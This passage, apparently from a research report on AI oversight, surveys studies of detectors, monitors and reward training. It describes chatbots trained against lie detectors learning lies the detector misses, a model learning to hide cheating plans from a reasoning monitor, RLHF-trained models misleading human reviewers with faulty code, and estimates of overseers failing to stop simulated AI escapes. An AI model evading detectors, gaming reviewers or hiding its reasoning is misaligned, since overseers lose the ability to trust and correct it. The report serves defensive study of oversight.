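The small model would be more useful if the overseer could tell which answers it had learned and which it had guessed. A small model that had learned 32% of the answers could then expose 32% of the leading model's errors without any false alarms, provided that it had learned the same share of answers to the questions the leading model gets wrong. The share is probably lower for those questions, because they are likely to be harder than average. Cross-model perplexity might help to separate learned answers from guesses, since a small model that hasn't learned the answer should spread its probability over several options.

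Adding small models to a vote gave mixed results. On the 400 pairs, the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a group of six leading and five small models reached 91.5%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the larger group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading models.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions and found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect. A small Qwen model sometimes matched GPT-4o as a checker, but in cases where neither helped much. Kim and colleagues point out that using a weaker model's answers as the answer key makes a stronger model look worse than it is, because every question that the stronger model gets right and the weaker one gets wrong counts as the stronger model's error.

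Smaller models sometimes correctly answer questions that larger ones get wrong. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models with 1 to 3 billion. They also trained the large models separately on the correct answers, then picked out the test questions that these versions still got wrong but the small models got right. The large models trained on the small models' answers got 42% of these questions right. The researchers estimate that fully using the small models' knowledge would raise accuracy about three percentage points above what training on correct answers can achieve. However, the small models had already trained on the task, and on average they were four points more accurate than the large models were before training.

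## What happens when a model is trained against its checker

Training can teach a model to get errors past a detector, even if no one intends it to cheat. Developers train language models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a detector's result affects the score, training favours whatever passes the detector, including errors it misses.

### How training selects for undetected errors

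Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 contain errors. A detector catches 80 of these and always misses the other 20, which contain a different kind of error. Each round of training halves the ratio of detectable errors to correct answers.

What happens to the other 20 depends on the rest of the reward. They may earn the same as correct answers, or they may earn more, for example because an invented success looks better than an honest failure. In the second row of this table, they become 1.5 times as common relative to correct answers in each round:

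| Errors caught / missed per 1,000 answers | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors earn the same as correct answers | 80 / 20 | 3 / 22 | 0 / 22 |
| Missed errors earn more | 80 / 20 | 2 / 144 | 0 / 562 |

Training has helped in the first case, where total errors fell from 100 to 22, but in the second case more than half of the answers are wrong. Alarms become rare in both cases, so an overseer who watches only the alarms can't tell which is happening.

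### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on chatbots. They built a set of 65,000 examples in which a chatbot knows something awkward. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example includes one truthful answer and one lie. The method has four steps:

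1. Train a lie detector on about 5% of the examples, using labels that show which answers are lies.
2. Run the detector on the rest. An expensive reviewer who recognises lies judges the flagged answers, and a cheap reviewer who tends to prefer lies judges the others. The experiment simulated both reviewers with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.
3. Use the rewards to choose between the two answers in each example. If the truth earns T and the lie earns L, the truth wins with probability e^T / (e^T + e^L). An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected one 12% of the time.
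4. Train the chatbot on these choices.

The results depended on the detector's accuracy and on the training method:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Chatbot's answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the chatbot writes several answers to each question and a second model, the reward model, scores them, so the chatbot can learn which lies score well. With DPO, it learns only from existing pairs of answers and can't try new ones. The chatbot trained with GRPO mostly lied when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies.

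Lying at random would have given the chatbot a lower average reward than telling the truth. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. At t = 57% this is 0.29, compared with 1 for the truth. The chatbot must therefore have learned which lies the detector misses, and nearly all of its lies did score below the detector's threshold.

The 95% detector didn't remove the incentive to lie, because an undetected lie still earned twice as much reward as the truth. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model never learned to favour undetected lies because there were so few of them. When they used a more powerful reward model, trained on the exact rewards, the chatbot generally lied more. The chatbot's honesty therefore depended partly on training missing a loophole that a better learner might find.

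Penalizing the chatbot for drifting from its starting version also helped. Developers often do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to an undetected-lie rate of about 90%, and a strong one to almost none. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed the same template, beginning with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The lies passed the detector, but anyone counting repeated phrases would have noticed them.

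### Larger models and unfamiliar data

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models would exploit the loophole. They repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, holding the drift at a divergence of about 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. The evidence of improvement was weaker for less accurate detectors.

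The 14% may overstate how many lies would have escaped the detector used in training. The researchers counted a lie as undetected if it scored below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training. In the 2025 study, a threshold of 0.999 caught only about 80% of lies.

Larger reward models did get better at favouring undetected lies, at least when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer. But the larger chatbots were more honest before the final stage of training, and the limit on drift kept them close to where they started. Some of the improvement therefore came from that initial honesty, and training that lets a model drift further might undo it. The limit was twice the drift reported for another model's final training run, but Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that very aggressive training may exceed it.

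Unfamiliar data caused more false alarms than size did. A detector set to catch 90% of lies flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers when it was trained on the same kind of data. Detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14% of honest Llama answers, Hollinsworth and colleagues report in their online summary. For Qwen, a detector trained on one of those datasets flagged between 43% and 67% of honest answers. A forensic test fails in the same way when its reference distribution is wrong.

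### What carries over to statistical traces

These detectors read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing an answer. They don't examine digits, spreads or contradictions, so there is no reason to expect the 70% and 90% figures to hold for tests that do. The figures would depend on the rewards and the data even for another lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues also expect that programs reading only the text would have done better on this task, because each conversation contains the facts that expose the lie.

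The selection effect should carry over, since it requires only that a detector's score affect the reward. The chatbots also had to evade the detector by changing their wording, just as they would to pass a test of their text. Altering their own internal activity alone wouldn't have helped, because the detector always read the original model's internal activity as that model processed the answer, even when a newly trained chatbot had written it.

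Cundy and Gleave also describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning. Training penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and the model learned to write reasoning that avoided triggering the monitor.

Many tests of surface traces would miss more than these lie detectors do. The best test of standard deviations in Hartgerink's first experiment caught 23% of the invented datasets, and the best table detector caught 22% of GPT-5.2's invented papers. Training against tests like these would reward many undetected fabrications. Even if a test caught every impossible average, a model penalised for them could learn either to run the experiment or to invent 28 ratings and calculate their average, which would pass the test.

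### Do errors collect where reviewers miss them?

Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of selection in AI systems that do safety research, because training on human approval favours errors that reviewers overlook. Human researchers also want approval, but training optimises an AI system's output for approval more strongly.

Another concern is that AI mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, an AI testing whether another model is secretly plotting might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to that model. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from signs that no human reviewer would check. If AI systems also design the safety metrics they optimise, a flaw in a metric will affect all the work that uses it. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in AI safety, developers might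 release a dangerous system before that happens.

Bowkis and colleagues offer few measurements and acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers asked people to judge answers from two small models before and after this training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

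| Wrong answers that reviewers approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. On programming tasks, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and after training, reviewers approved wrong answers 18.3 percentage points more often. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed reviewers' own tests, were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

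The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. As a result, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task was less affected, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

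The original reading experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. The reward model couldn't check the answers, as in weak oversight, but the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer either. A better test would give the full story only to the model being trained, to see whether a model that can find the right answer still gives it when only persuasiveness is rewarded. Neither team reports trying this. The lie-detector experiments come closer, since those chatbots had all the facts and still learned to lie, although the researchers had designed the rewards to favour undetected lies.

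There is less evidence about mistakes that don't resemble human ones. The real but misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI agents' papers may be an example. Such mistakes can be easier to detect statistically, because a comparison with genuine outputs can flag errors nobody anticipated, while human reviewers tend to look for familiar ones. For example, counting was enough to expose Llama 3's repetitive coin tosses. If the comparison affects the reward, training will tend to make these mistakes harder to detect this way.

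### When the overseer is much weaker

Each lie detector used a model of the same size as the chatbot it checked, so the detectors improved as the chatbots got larger. Their success with larger chatbots therefore doesn't show that a weak overseer can detect a stronger model's lies.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the overseer is weaker. They had language models play four games against each other and rated them using the Elo system from chess. If two players' ratings differ by a gap g, the weaker one's chance of winning is

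1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)),

which is 1 in 11 for a gap of 400 points. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game, because greater general ability may help one role more than the other.

They used these ratings to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, and five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these success rates for a total gap of 400 points:

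| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious feature in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than guessing, which would succeed 50% of the time. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

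These figures are extrapolations from games between older models that the researchers had told to act as opponents. In Wargames, another model decided whether the escape had succeeded. Encouragingly, extra ability helped the overseer more than it helped the opponent in every game except Backdoor Code. There, stronger models won more often because more of their hidden features worked, and those features were no harder to find. The overseers judged arguments, code or plans directly, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with a statistical test or an independent record of their opponents' actions.

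### Rewarding the model or saving the test for audits

A developer with a useful test can include it in the training reward or use it only to audit finished work. The toy example shows how different the results can be after ten rounds:

| Errors caught / missed per 1,000 answers | Test affects the reward | Test used only for audits |
|---|---|---|
| Errors earn no more than correct answers | 0 / 22 | 80 / 20 |
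| Undetected errors earn more | 0 / 562 | 692 / 173 |

In the first row, using the test in training is more convenient than auditing, because it leaves about as many missed errors and nobody has to redo the 80 flagged answers. If the test also flags 5% of correct answers, auditing means checking another 45 answers that were already correct.

In the second row, the audited model makes more errors in total, because nothing in its training penalises the detectable ones. But an overseer who redoes every flagged answer lets through 173 errors instead of 562. The number of errors caught also rises from 80 to 692, a clear warning that training has gone wrong. If the test affects the reward, this warning disappears.

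A developer can combine the two policies by using one test in training and keeping another for audits. Cundy and Gleave recommend this as an extra precaution when a lie detector influences the reward. They also recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method with less experimentation and a strong limit on drift. The second test has to catch errors that the first one misses. For example, a test that would otherwise catch 80% of those errors may catch none if it relies on the same features as the first.

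Even the detector used in training may still be somewhat useful. In the 2025 experiment, many of the evasive chatbot's lies scored below the threshold but well above honest answers. Lowering the threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

Audits can also gradually become a form of training. Suppose a developer changes a flawed model each time it fails an audit, then audits it again. If every flawed version has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass. To avoid this, the developer has to find out why a model failed instead of making changes until a version passes.

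### Giving the overseer more information

An audit's success also depends on what the overseer does with a warning. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one model tried to sell another a used car with a hidden transmission fault. A small third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller was hiding something. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but less capable buyers still often accepted bad deals.

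Some overseers have the opposite problem and reject too much. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five AI overseers to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or broke exactly one. Every overseer judged each recommendation several times, sometimes with only the reviews and sometimes also with a record of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken to check its answer.

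The overseers wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations without the record and 60% with a detailed one. They caught about 99% of the errors without a record, so there was almost no room for improvement. The reviews contained the evidence of every error, so the study doesn't show whether a record would help expose a hidden error.

The effect varied widely between models. With the most elaborate record, a Qwen model's rate of false rejections rose from 58% to 96%, and its stated confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and these increases could be due to chance.

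About 60% of the false rejections happened because the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated that complaint and reduced false rejections. Even with labels, longer records made the three more susceptible models reject more correct work. For example, a Gemma model's false rejections rose from 5% to 30%. When no review confirmed that a restaurant met a requirement, some overseers treated the requirement as unmet.

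Chen and colleagues calculate that, without labels, the detailed record is worth showing only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. The records in this experiment were standard descriptions of checks that may never have happened, not independent logs of what a model did.
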